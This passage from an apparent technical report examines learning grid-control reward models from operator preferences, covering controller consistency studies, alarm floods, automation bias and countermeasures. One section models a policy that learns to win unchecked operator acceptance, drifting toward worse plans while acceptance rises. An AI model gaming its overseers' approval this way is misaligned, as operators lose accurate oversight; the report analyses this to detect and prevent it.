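*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) draws on Gary Klein's research on firefighters whose intuition works and Daniel Kahneman's research on intuition that fails. It concludes that experience produces reliable intuition under two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler) describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions of this kind.

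Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. People often feel sure because their information is consistent, even when it is bad. Weighting labels by operators' stated confidence would therefore not reliably remove the bad ones.

Applied to grid operation, the two conditions give a different answer for each task.

| Task | Do visible cues predict the outcome? | When does the operator learn the result? | How much practice? |
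|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing supply and demand | Yes, through frequency and area control error | Within minutes | Every shift |
| Relieving a forecast overload | Mostly, with the help of a simulation | Within hours, but only for the remedy chosen | Frequent on a congested grid |
| Judging whether an unusual topology will hamper repairs or restoration | Partly | Days later, or never | Occasional |
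| Preventing a cascading blackout | Weakly | Almost never | Mostly in training simulators |

Daily balancing meets both conditions, and congestion management, where operators' preferences matter most, comes close.

Operators get few chances to learn blackout prevention from experience. If a grid suffers one severe disturbance every 20 years, an operator who works for 30 years on a rota of five crews can expect to be on shift for 0.3 of these events, and about three operators in four would retire without having handled one. Ordinary storms teach them little about prevention, because an operator who orders redispatch before every storm sees the grid survive each time and cannot tell whether the redispatch was necessary.

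Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he gave them the disease because he did not wash his hands.

Training simulators give operators some of the practice they lack. Klein's fire commanders drew on imagined and simulated fires as well as real ones. However, an operator trained on a simulator learns its cues, which may differ from those of the live grid.

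Where cues are weak, statistical formulas often do better than people, largely because they apply the same rule every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better than people in 63, equally well in 65 and worse in 8. But a formula needs a measurable outcome and many similar past cases, and blackouts provide few such cases. For rare emergencies, hard limits and physical simulation are a sounder basis for control policies than operators' labels or statistics.

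In a 1992 review summarised by Kahneman and Klein, the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. The good performers included livestock judges, test pilots, grain inspectors and accountants, while the poor performers included stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. For example, an auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but bad at detecting fraud.

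Grid operators probably belong on both lists too. Shanteau also found that experts judge static things better than changing ones, which is a reason to put less trust in operators' judgements of a changing grid. Engineers should therefore decide task by task which labels to trust, since an operator who has managed congestion well for 20 years may still judge cascading failures poorly.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

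Skilled people may still answer the same question differently on different days. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment that Westin ran with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn to test whether air traffic controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved problems exactly as they did. The researchers faked the machine because none existed.

Sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees, first worked through two-minute traffic scenarios by hand. In each scenario, two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other, and the controllers could change headings and speeds but not altitudes. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice. The controllers then repeated the scenarios with what they believed was an automated aid, which proposed a solution and gave them 15 seconds to accept or reject it.

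Half the proposals were the controller's own earlier solution to the same scenario. The rest came from a colleague who had solved it safely but differently, for instance by turning the other aircraft. The researchers disguised repeated scenarios by rotating the map and renaming the exit points. Controllers said afterwards they had not recognised their own work.

They accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average against 5.9. That still left 64 of 256 cases in which a controller rejected a solution that he or she had previously chosen. (Westin describes 16 advised scenarios per controller, which would make 256 pieces of advice in all, but reports results for 512. The discrepancy leaves the percentages as they are but makes their precision uncertain.)

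The 25% is not an error rate, because the researchers had told controllers that the advice would always work but might not be the best, and had encouraged them to look for something they preferred. The manual scenarios also always came first, so some controllers may have found a better solution in the intervening weeks. The gap of 18 percentage points between the two kinds of advice is more informative, because these complications affected both kinds. It suggests that controllers have preferences of their own that last at least a few weeks.

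Workload affected acceptance almost as much as whose solution was being proposed. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, and Westin suspects that they did not fully evaluate it under time pressure. A reward model trained on accepted proposals would therefore partly reflect how busy the controllers were. Collecting comparisons outside live operation, without time pressure, would avoid this.

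*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) reports a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers and trainees that tested three explanations for the rejections. The first was dislike of machines. Five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed either to another controller or to software. On a questionnaire they preferred the human adviser, but in the simulator they treated the two alike. With so few people, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

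The second explanation was the display. Nine trainees used two versions, and they changed speeds more often with the one that showed at a glance how a speed change would affect a conflict. With that version, they also agreed more with colleagues' solutions than with their own earlier ones, which they had worked out on the plainer display. Neither the display nor the source of the solution had a significant effect on acceptance in this small group. Still, a system operator that redesigned its control-room screens might have to collect some of its labels again.

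### How often people repeat themselves

The third explanation was that controllers are inconsistent. Each controller had unknowingly faced the same conflict four times, so the researchers went back to the manual solutions to test this. They counted a controller as consistent if at least three of the four solutions matched.

At Shannon, controllers' consistency depended on the conflict and on how finely the researchers compared solutions. The broadest comparison was of which aircraft ended up ahead of the other. By that measure, 15, 7, 13 and 16 of the 16 controllers were consistent in the four conflicts. The finest comparison covered which aircraft the controller instructed, whether the instruction changed heading or speed, and in which direction. In the second conflict, only one controller was consistent at that level, and the 63 recorded solutions included 32 different ones.

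The test is easier to pass than it looks. With two possible outcomes, a controller who flipped a coin each time would get at least three matches out of four with probability

$$2 \times \frac{4+1}{16} = 0.625 ,$$

so coin-flipping would make about ten controllers in 16 look consistent. The scores of 15 and 16 are far above that, while the score of 7 gives no sign of a stable preference. In the two conflicts with the highest scores, all the consistent controllers also chose the same aircraft to go ahead. The layout of those conflicts favoured one solution, so the consistency probably came from the problem more than from personal habit.

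For the Swedish group, the researchers designed a symmetrical conflict with no obvious answer and counted participants as consistent if they made the same choice at least three times out of four. *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) reports that 8 of the 14 participants were consistent about which aircraft ended up ahead, which is no better than chance. Participants were more consistent about whether they turned an aircraft behind or in front of the other, regardless of which aircraft they turned. Six made the same choice all four times, compared with about two expected by chance. All five experienced controllers were consistent on this measure, as were six of the nine trainees.

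Those habits conflicted between participants, seven of whom usually turned the aircraft behind and four of whom usually turned it in front. Eight participants stepped in within the same 15-second window each time, while the others' timing varied by 22 to 35 seconds.

Participants also made different choices in the simulator from the ones they said they would make. When the researchers showed them a still picture of the conflict, four said they would turn one particular aircraft behind the other. Nobody proposed the reverse, though it was one of the most common solutions in the simulator. Labels that operators give while looking at a diagram may likewise differ from the choices they make as a situation unfolds.

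An earlier study that Westin reviews comes closer to preference labelling. Controllers saw seven still pictures of air traffic, two at a time, and said which was more complex. The researcher then scored each controller's answers from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 1 (random). Only one in five controllers scored below the recommended limit of 0.1, though other research has found controllers consistent in judging complexity. If operators compared grid segments as inconsistently as the controllers in the earlier study, a Bradley–Terry model would still produce a single score for each segment, and the contradictions would not be visible in those scores.

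Consistency alone does not make someone an expert, because an operator who approved every plan would be perfectly consistent and of no use. An index that Shanteau helped to develop takes account of this:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{variation between judgements of different cases}}{\text{variation between repeated judgements of the same case}} .$$

A high index value means that the person distinguishes between cases and does so reliably. The index needs no correct answers, which suits topology planning, where there are often none. In a realistic simulation with twelve air traffic controllers, those who were less consistent tended to let aircraft get too close more often and for longer, although the correlation was moderate. A system operator could compute the index from a few dozen repeated comparisons before deciding whose labels to use, but a high score would not prove that the judgements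 were right, because someone can be consistently wrong.

### Crews and grid operators

Grid operators work in teams, and teams differ as well. In the International Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Empirical Study, crews from nuclear plants handled the same emergencies in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Despite similar training and written procedures, they differed in how quickly they diagnosed a leaking steam generator and in how they reached the diagnosis. The study examined performance in emergencies and did not collect preferences.

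In air traffic control, Westin cites evidence that working methods vary between countries and even between control centres in the same country, and that some differences come from the instructor who trained the controller. Labels from one grid control room might therefore be poorly suited to a neighbouring one, even if both ran similar equipment.

Research on grid operators describes how they decide but does not measure how consistently they do so. Leyli-abadi and colleagues summarise an early example, in which Greitzer and colleagues applied naturalistic decision making, the tradition Klein helped found, to power grids. In their account, an operator picks up cues from the grid and runs a mental simulation to anticipate the effect of a control action. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process in which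 software replaces the mental simulation.

Klein found the same pattern among fire commanders, who usually considered a single option and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. Choosing between two finished segments is a different task. Operators might judge pairs more reliably if they could open each segment in their usual simulation tool before answering. This would add minutes to every comparison, but it would use a skill they already have.

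Each comparison also comes from one person, but several people may share a decision in a control room. Mussi and colleagues note that operating rules name a lead operator in advance for problems involving more than one centre. Asking a crew to label segments together would be closer to real practice, but members may defer to the lead or to each other. Westin and colleagues warn that group methods can exaggerate agreement in this way. Operators could sensibly label the pairs separately first, then discuss the ones they disagree on.

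### Error, style and missing information

Labels can conflict because someone made a mistake, because two competent people prefer different things, or because an operator knew something the label does not record. The usual pipeline treats all three as random noise, but they need to be handled differently, and engineers can only tell them apart by collecting more than one label per pair.

Asking the same operator the same question again exposes mistakes. Suppose a pair has an obvious answer and the operator gives it with probability $q$. Two separate answers then match with probability

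$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 .$$

If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, $q$ is 0.95 and the answers to a repeated pair match 90.5% of the time. If 20% are random, they match 82% of the time. About 200 repeated pairs would be enough to tell these two cases apart, which would take less than seven hours at two minutes per pair. This is worth the time because the blackout risk that a trained policy tolerates can depend heavily on $q$.

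The repeated pairs must have obvious answers, since operators can reasonably waver when two options are nearly equal. If the Bradley–Terry model gives one segment a 73% chance of winning, even a careful operator's repeated answers will match only about 61% of the time. Operators also shouldn't be able to tell that a pair is a repeat. Rotating the map worked for an invented piece of airspace, but grid operators would recognise their own substations even when rotated. Waiting several weeks and changing all the loads slightly might work better.

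Repeating a question can improve the labels as well as measure the operator's consistency. If an operator is right 80% of the time, the majority of three answers is right about 90% of the time, though this requires three times as many answers. Repetition helps only with mistakes that vary between repeats, since an operator who misunderstands how a protection relay behaves will give the same wrong answer each time.

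Fitting a model to many labels also averages out occasional mistakes. Kahneman and Klein describe evidence for this from a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, using the 11 test scores the clinician had seen. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's rule without the day-to-day variation.

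A reward model could improve on its operators in the same way, but Goldberg's task was more favourable. His formula had access to everything the clinicians saw, whereas a grid reward model may lack some of the operator's information. Goldberg could also check the formula's answers against independent diagnoses, and there is no equivalent check for unwritten constraints.

Differences of style call for models that keep operators apart, because pooled labels make an evenly split group look indifferent. A grid policy trained on such labels might alternate between two good configurations. One remedy is to give each operator $i$ a reward

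$$r_i(s,a) = r_{\text{shared}}(s,a) + d_i(s,a),$$

where $d_i$ is a personal correction that training keeps small unless the operator's labels clearly support it. The shared part learns from everyone, so each person needs to supply fewer labels than a separate model would require.

*Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes field studies with 35 working controllers in two EU countries. The researchers recorded how each controller solved conflicts and trained a machine-learning system on the recordings. They then compared advice from a model of the individual, a model of the group's average behaviour, and an optimised model. In simulations with 34 controllers, a team that included Westin, Borst and Hilburn found that the degree of personalisation affected how controllers responded to the advice and how well they resolved conflicts. The recordings are demonstrations, so the result does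 not show that the same approach would work with preference comparisons.

Personal models suit advice better than direct control, because a substation configuration can stay in place for days and the next shift has to work with the previous shift's preferences. Westin and colleagues raise the same concern about handovers between air traffic controllers. To train one policy for all operators, engineers could look for a level at which operators agree. Several of the Shannon conflicts had a widely preferred outcome that controllers reached by different means. Grid operators might similarly agree on which lines to relieve and how much margin to leave, but disagree on which coupler to open. If so, engineers would find more agreement by having the reward model score the resulting state of the grid rather than each switching action.

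The third cause, missing information, can look like either of the others. Mussi and colleagues list information an operator needs that a simulated segment could easily omit, including how urgent planned maintenance is, how long equipment must rest before it can switch again, and whether a storm, a protest or a major public event is coming. They also define a "last time to decide", the deadline for solving a problem minus the time a remedy takes to work. If a line will trip at 18:30 and a power plant needs 90 minutes to start, the last time to order redispatch from that plant is 17:00. An operator may therefore prefer redispatch at 16:50 and switching at 17:10 with identical flows on the screen, and will look inconsistent if the reward model's inputs omit the deadline.

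Asking for a reason with each label would catch some of this, but people often cannot explain their own skill. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but who at first could not say how. Researchers took them through specific past cases in detail and identified signs of infection, some of which were missing from the medical literature. In another technique, which Klein calls a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and spend two minutes writing down why. Operators could do this for a proposed topology, and their answers might reveal constraints that no comparison would.

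A stated reason can also be wrong, so engineers should test it. If an operator says she rejected a plan because no maintenance crew was available, they can show her the same pair of plans later with a crew on duty. If her answer changes, the crew schedule belongs in the reward model's inputs, or in the safety filter as a constraint. If it doesn't, they should keep looking. Interviews and follow-up pairs take much longer than a single comparison, so they are best kept for cases where individually consistent operators disagree.

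## Experiments and field data: alarms and trust in automation

The air traffic controllers at Shannon judged one conflict at a time in a simulator, whereas a grid operator on shift handles alarms, phone calls and several problems at once. When operators accept an advisory tool's proposals, their decisions reflect how busy, tired or trusting they are as well as what they think of each proposal. This makes a log of accepted proposals less reliable as training data, although any control room with such a tool can collect one with no extra work.

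### More alarms than an operator can handle

International standards define an alarm as a notice of a malfunction or abnormal condition that needs a timely response. In *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices*, Bhatt, Patel and colleagues (2017) take "timely" to mean anything from immediately to within 30 minutes. Transmission control rooms often show alarms in the same scrolling list as status updates and messages meant for maintenance staff.

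The industrial guide EEMUA 191 recommends an average of 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, and a peak of no more than ten in ten minutes. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart treat about 150 a day as acceptable and 300 as the most one operator can manage. Drawing on these documents, the Institution of Chemical Engineers defines an alarm flood as starting when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ending when fewer than five do. The equipment supplier Emerson lists a typical target of being in flood less than 1% of the time.

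Real sites far exceed these figures. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the EEMUA benchmark with industry data from Matrikon, which sells alarm-management software and so has an interest in showing a problem. Bhatt and colleagues report six months of data from one switching desk at FirstEnergy, a US utility.

| Setting | Average alarms per day | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191 benchmark | 144 | 10 in ten minutes |
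| Oil and gas (Matrikon) | 1,200 | 220 in ten minutes |
| Petrochemicals (Matrikon) | 1,500 | 180 in ten minutes |
| Power sector (Matrikon) | 2,000 | 350 in ten minutes |
| FirstEnergy transmission desk | 786 | 6,467 in one day |

The FirstEnergy desk was in flood 26.3% of the time, and even its quietest day, with 170 alarms, was above the EEMUA average. The six-month total of 275,565 is about 1,520 a day, nearly twice the stated average. The stated average probably leaves out messages that a value has returned to normal, which made up almost half of the total. One device at one substation produced about 11% of all alarms. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the utility was asking operators to decide which alarms to ignore.

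Priority levels often fail to help with that decision. The EEMUA guide recommends giving 5% of alarms high priority, but Matrikon's figure for actual sites was 35%. In a dissertation using data from two companies, Hills found a high-priority share five to six times the standard's limit.

Some utilities are cutting the number of alarms. *Keeping Up with the Landscape* (Hemmati, Custer and colleagues, 2023) describes a review at the American utility OG&E, whose distribution operators have to acknowledge thousands of alarms a day. The review began with reclosers, switches that open on a fault and then try to close again. Specialists and senior operators went through 102 types of recloser signal and kept the nine they judged to need action. Under the new rules, one kind of recloser would have produced 1,057 alarms in May 2023 instead of 184,782. This estimate comes from applying the rules to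 old logs, so it does not show whether operators respond better with fewer alarms.

Alarm floods are worst in emergencies. Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by the British safety regulator HSE, also reports that the displays gave no overview of the process and that an excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. According to the regulator's full 1997 report, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, which is one every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the peak rate that EEMUA recommends. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms. According to the Energy Institute, they received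 300 to 400 on a typical day and 8,500 during one incident. Missing alarms can also mislead operators, as they did in the 2003 North American blackout, when alarm software failed without warning.

During an alarm flood, an operator acknowledges alarms mainly to clear the screen. Acknowledging an alarm changes only its status on the display. In *OperAItor* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that run a chemical plant, an acknowledgement likewise neither alters the process nor releases a protective interlock. If engineers treated acknowledgements as a sign that operators found the situation acceptable, a flood like the one at Milford Haven could add 25 false approvals a minute to the training data.

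### False alarms and missed problems

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, explain this for cars, and the same arithmetic applies to grids. Suppose that one five-minute interval in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector raises an alarm in 99% of dangerous intervals and 1% of safe ones. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

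$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09 .$$

The operator would get about three false alarms a day and one genuine alarm every three and a half days. Suppose engineers raise the threshold until only 0.1% of safe intervals trigger an alarm, and the detector misses 10% of the dangerous ones. Nearly half of its alarms would then be genuine. Safety engineers usually prefer more false alarms to more missed dangers. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in which designers set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. With so many false alarms, people trust the alarms less, respond more slowly and sometimes don't respond at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

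*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared how false alarms and misses affect compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it doesn't. In theory, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance.

Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They pressed a key when the reading left a permitted range, a failure that occurred in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

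Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were the worst at detecting failures. Their sensitivity score was 2.04, compared with 2.61 for the miss-prone aid, 3.03 for no aid and 3.20 for the perfect aid. For an unbiased person, these scores correspond to about 85%, 90%, 94% and 95% correct. Only the false-alarm-prone aid was significantly worse than no aid. Students using it agreed with 35% of the false alarms. They also did worse at the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, presumably because they kept checking the gauge themselves. False alarms had therefore weakened reliance as well as compliance.

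Dixon and colleagues' experiment had only about eight students in each group, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, and other experiments differ on how strongly people react to false alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that drivers ignored warnings that included false alarms, whether or not the system was fairly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, 44% of the third group's alarms were false, compared with 91% in the grid example above, so the effect may be larger in a control room.

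An operator's response to one warning depends on the warnings before it, which complicates preference learning. An operator who dismisses an overload warning after nine false ones may not have looked at it. A reward model whose only input is the current state of the grid would learn from that dismissal to rate the overload as harmless.

Better forecasts would help with both missed overloads and false alarms. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reviews papers for the 2026 meeting of CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers. One method it describes forecasts the probability of congestion and misses significantly fewer overloads than a conventional forecast at the same false-alarm rate.

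### Calibrated trust and complacency

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Miscalibrated trust leads people to use automation where it fails or ignore it where it works.

Operators' trust should match a tool's reliability in each kind of situation as well as on average. Suppose a tool's proposals are sound for 98% of ordinary overloads but only 60% of those that follow two simultaneous outages. An operator with calibrated trust would check the second kind much more closely. An operator who treats every proposal as 95% reliable may be right on average and still accept bad advice after a double outage. A general trust score, such as operators gave the GridOptions tool, can't be used to tell these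 two operators apart.

Behaviour does not reveal trust directly either. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* notes that different states of mind can produce the same pattern of compliance and reliance. An operator might accept a proposal because she checked it, because she trusts the tool, or because another line is about to trip.

The more reliable a tool is, the less people tend to check it. Researchers call this complacency when poor monitoring leads someone to miss an automation failure or respond late. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment the paper summarises, people caught more of an unreliable system's failures than of a reliable one's, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

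Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, can lead operators to follow wrong advice or miss problems that the software didn't flag. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, trace both complacency and automation bias to attention. People with several tasks move their attention away from the one that automation seems to be handling. Practice and instructions to stay alert do not reliably prevent this.

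Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but it made people worse at recovering when the automation failed. This harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In a power grid, that is the difference between a tool that highlights an overloaded line and a policy that proposes a switching action. Advisory policies may therefore reduce operators' routine workload but leave them less prepared to respond when the policy is wrong.

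### Operators and other experts with software advice

In *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)*, Burnham, Stamber and colleagues (2016) had six operators from Green Mountain Power, a Vermont utility, restore supply after simulated faults on a distribution grid. Each operator worked through five scenarios. In three of them, software located the fault and proposed switching actions to isolate it and reconnect customers.

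In most cases, the operators used the software's plan as a guide for switching by hand instead of carrying it out directly. A log of button presses would record these plans as unused even though they shaped what the operators did. The most experienced operator, who also knew that part of the grid well, was the slowest. He made sure he understood every suggestion, but he also struggled with the unfamiliar interface, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from careful checking.

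In a scenario that should have had no automated advice, the software mistakenly showed a plan from a different scenario, with switching at a location unrelated to the outage. The operator followed it and took several minutes to notice the error. However, other operators disagreed with part of a plan in another scenario. Burnham and colleagues stress that the sample is too small for statistical conclusions, and the operators had only just learned to use the software.

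Recent experiments with AI advice have also shown automation bias, though usually less among experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that advice generally improved pathologists' performance, and that automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. The pathologists were often reluctant to accept advice, correct or not, that contradicted their first assessment. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it may have made it more severe. The sample contained few cases of automation bias, so a change in frequency could have gone undetected.

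*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of 13 studies, suggests that findings on automation bias depend on who is tested and on what task. Nine studies found automation bias, often among online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic work, and all four studies that found no automation bias were of this kind. Grid operators are experts with a strong interest in getting the answer right, so studies of online workers probably overstate how readily operators accept bad advice.

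The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In a control room, accepting a proposal might take one click, while rejecting it could mean finding and simulating an alternative. Operators are probably even more tempted to accept when they are tired at the end of a night shift.

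### How a policy learns to get accepted

A policy trained on accepted proposals learns which proposals operators accept under those conditions. This can improve the policy at first and then make it worse, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an advisory tool offers two kinds of plan for relieving overloads. Short plans have one switching action but leave little margin for the evening peak, while full plans have more steps and keep the margin. Operators who check proposals in their simulation tool accept 40% of short plans and 90% of full ones. Operators who don't check accept 60% of full plans and 95% of short ones, because a single step looks harmless.

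After each round, engineers retrain the policy to imitate the proposals that operators accepted. If $x_n$ is the share of short plans in round $n$, and operators accept short plans at rate $a_n$ and full plans at rate $b_n$, the share in the next round is

$$x_{n+1} = \frac{x_n a_n}{x_n a_n + (1-x_n)\, b_n}.$$

As operators get used to the tool, they check fewer proposals.

| Round | Proposals checked | Short plans accepted | Full plans accepted | Short plans as a share of proposals | Overall acceptance |
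|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 51% | 84% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 62% | 78% | 37.8% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 40% | 73% | 72% | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| 4 | 20% | 84% | 66% | 32.9% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 84% | 66% | 38.4% | 72.9% |
| 6 | 20% | 84% | 66% | 44.2% | 74.0% |
| 7 | 20% | 84% | 66% | 50.2% | 75.0% |
| 8 | 20% | 84% | 66% | 56.2% | 76.1% |

In the first round, operators check most proposals and reject about half of the short plans, so the policy learns to offer fewer of them. The policy improves again in the second round, and operators now see better advice and check less of it. By the third round, they accept short plans about as often as the others, and training has almost no effect. From round 4, unchecked acceptances dominate and the policy moves back towards short plans. By round 7 it has lost all its gains, and by round 16 about 90% of its proposals are short plans.

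Overall acceptance rises in almost every round. A manager who judged the tool by that figure would conclude that it was improving, even though it was getting worse from round 4. The direction reverses when operators check fewer than about 41% of proposals.

A policy that maximises predicted acceptance would change faster than one that imitates accepted proposals. If trained on round 4 data, the maximising policy would propose only short plans, because operators accept 84% of those and 66% of longer ones. Keeping the policy close to its previous version would slow the change without altering its direction. A safety filter that looks one step ahead would not prevent the change either, because short plans cause trouble only at the evening peak.

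Both assumptions behind the example have some support. Complacency research suggests that people check reliable tools less, and the Shannon controllers accepted more advice when traffic was heavy. Measuring how quickly and how far checking declines in a control room would require observing operators over months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that measure such effects of repeated use. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to address feedback loops, the general form of this problem.

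### Collecting labels away from the pressure

One countermeasure is blind comparison. An operator sees the policy's plan beside an alternative, in random order, without knowing which is which, and neither is the default. Rejecting the policy's plan then takes no more effort than accepting it. The experiment with 2,784 people supports equalising the effort. It also gives some reason to hide the source, because people with a favourable view of AI corrected fewer errors. However, Westin's small test with Swedish controllers suggests that hiding the source may not matter, because the stated source made no clear difference to acceptance.

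In a variant, operators choose their own remedy before they see the software's. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), military cadets and members of the public classified aircraft, then saw advice and kept or changed their answers. The advice could not have influenced the first answer, so comparing it with the second shows the advice's effect.

Research in medical imaging provides evidence that the order matters. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compares ways of showing people where software suspects a cancer. Participants who searched the image first and then saw the software's marks missed 21% of cancers, while those who could call up the marks when they chose missed 32%. False alarms did not increase. The two figures come from separate experiments, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The pathologists' reluctance to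 abandon a first assessment suggests that operators who commit to a remedy early may reject a better one. This matters less for training labels, because engineers can use the first judgement alone.

Operators can also label recorded situations off shift. With no alarms to clear, they can open each plan in their simulation tool and check the evening peak before they answer. The evidence for this is indirect: the Shannon controllers' higher acceptance in heavy traffic, and signs in the pathology study that time pressure made mistakes worse. At two minutes per pair, 40 operators each spending half an hour a week would produce 600 comparisons weekly.

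Off-shift labelling also lets engineers use data they would otherwise have to discard. If the FirstEnergy desk left alarm floods out of its training data, it would lose the data from about a quarter of its operating time, including many of the emergencies for which labels are scarcest. Operators could judge those periods later if the recording includes what they knew at the time. A quiet replay can't reproduce every pressure that determined which remedies were practical, so operators should be able to mark a plan as sound in principle but too slow to carry out.

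The third countermeasure is to plant errors by including some proposals with known flaws and counting how many the operators catch. Unlike the acceptance rate, this measures checking directly. If operators catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With 60 of 100, it narrows to about 50–70%. In the example above, engineers could have spotted the problem from a drop in the catch rate between rounds, while overall acceptance was still rising.

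The wrong plan in the Vermont experiment was in effect a planted error, and it revealed unchecked acceptance that ordinary results would have hidden. This single case shows that planted errors can detect such acceptance, but not that they make operators more careful afterwards. Complacency research gives some reason to expect that they would, since people monitor less reliable systems more closely. However, the false-alarm experiments suggest that operators who see too many bad proposals may start to ignore good ones.

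Planted errors should be used only in simulators and labelling sessions, because an operator who misses one on a live grid could carry out the flawed plan. They should also resemble the mistakes the policy is likely to make. An operator who spots every plan that overloads a line, which the safety filter would stop anyway, may still miss a plan that leaves too little margin for the evening.

The log of accepted and rejected proposals can still help engineers choose what to replay. Proposals that an operator accepted within seconds during an alarm flood are good candidates, as are those an operator replaced.

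## Observation: decision tools in working control rooms

Few control rooms have a tool whose accepted proposals could serve as training data. The best-documented one is GridOptions, which senior operators at TenneT use to plan switching on part of the Dutch grid. Its use shows how operators choose among plans that software has prepared, though the tool doesn't learn from their choices or control any equipment.

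### How GridOptions builds its list of plans

GridOptions covers a stretch of the 110 kV grid with nine substations that it may reconfigure. Land there is cheap, and many solar parks have asked to connect. Operators check the grid's security on the evening before the day in question, so they can wait about an hour for results. Each plan specifies a topology for every time step of the day. Viebahn and colleagues describe how the software produces the plans:

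1. It calculates the flows for every permitted topology at every time step, both for the intact grid and after each single failure. This stage uses a fast approximation that ignores voltage. A permitted topology has at most three open couplers, and no single failure may cut off part of the grid.
2. It keeps the topologies that stay within limits for long stretches of the day.
3. It searches for sequences of these topologies that minimise a weighted sum of five quantities: loading on the intact grid, loading after a failure, the number of times the topology changes, the number of open couplers, and the amount of switching at each change. It repeats the search with many random sets of weights.
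4. It groups the resulting plans by the substations they use and picks a few from each group, which leaves 20 to 30 plans.
5. TenneT's usual simulation program recalculates these plans with full physics and sends the results to a dashboard.

Because the weights in step 3 are random, nobody has to decide in advance how much switching a given reduction in loading is worth. The operator decides by picking a plan. For each plan and time step, the dashboard shows the highest loading with and without a failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. The operator can also open the detailed flows after each failure and the drawings of the altered substations. One plan keeps every coupler closed all day, and operators prefer it whenever it works. When it doesn't, relatively simple alternatives can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

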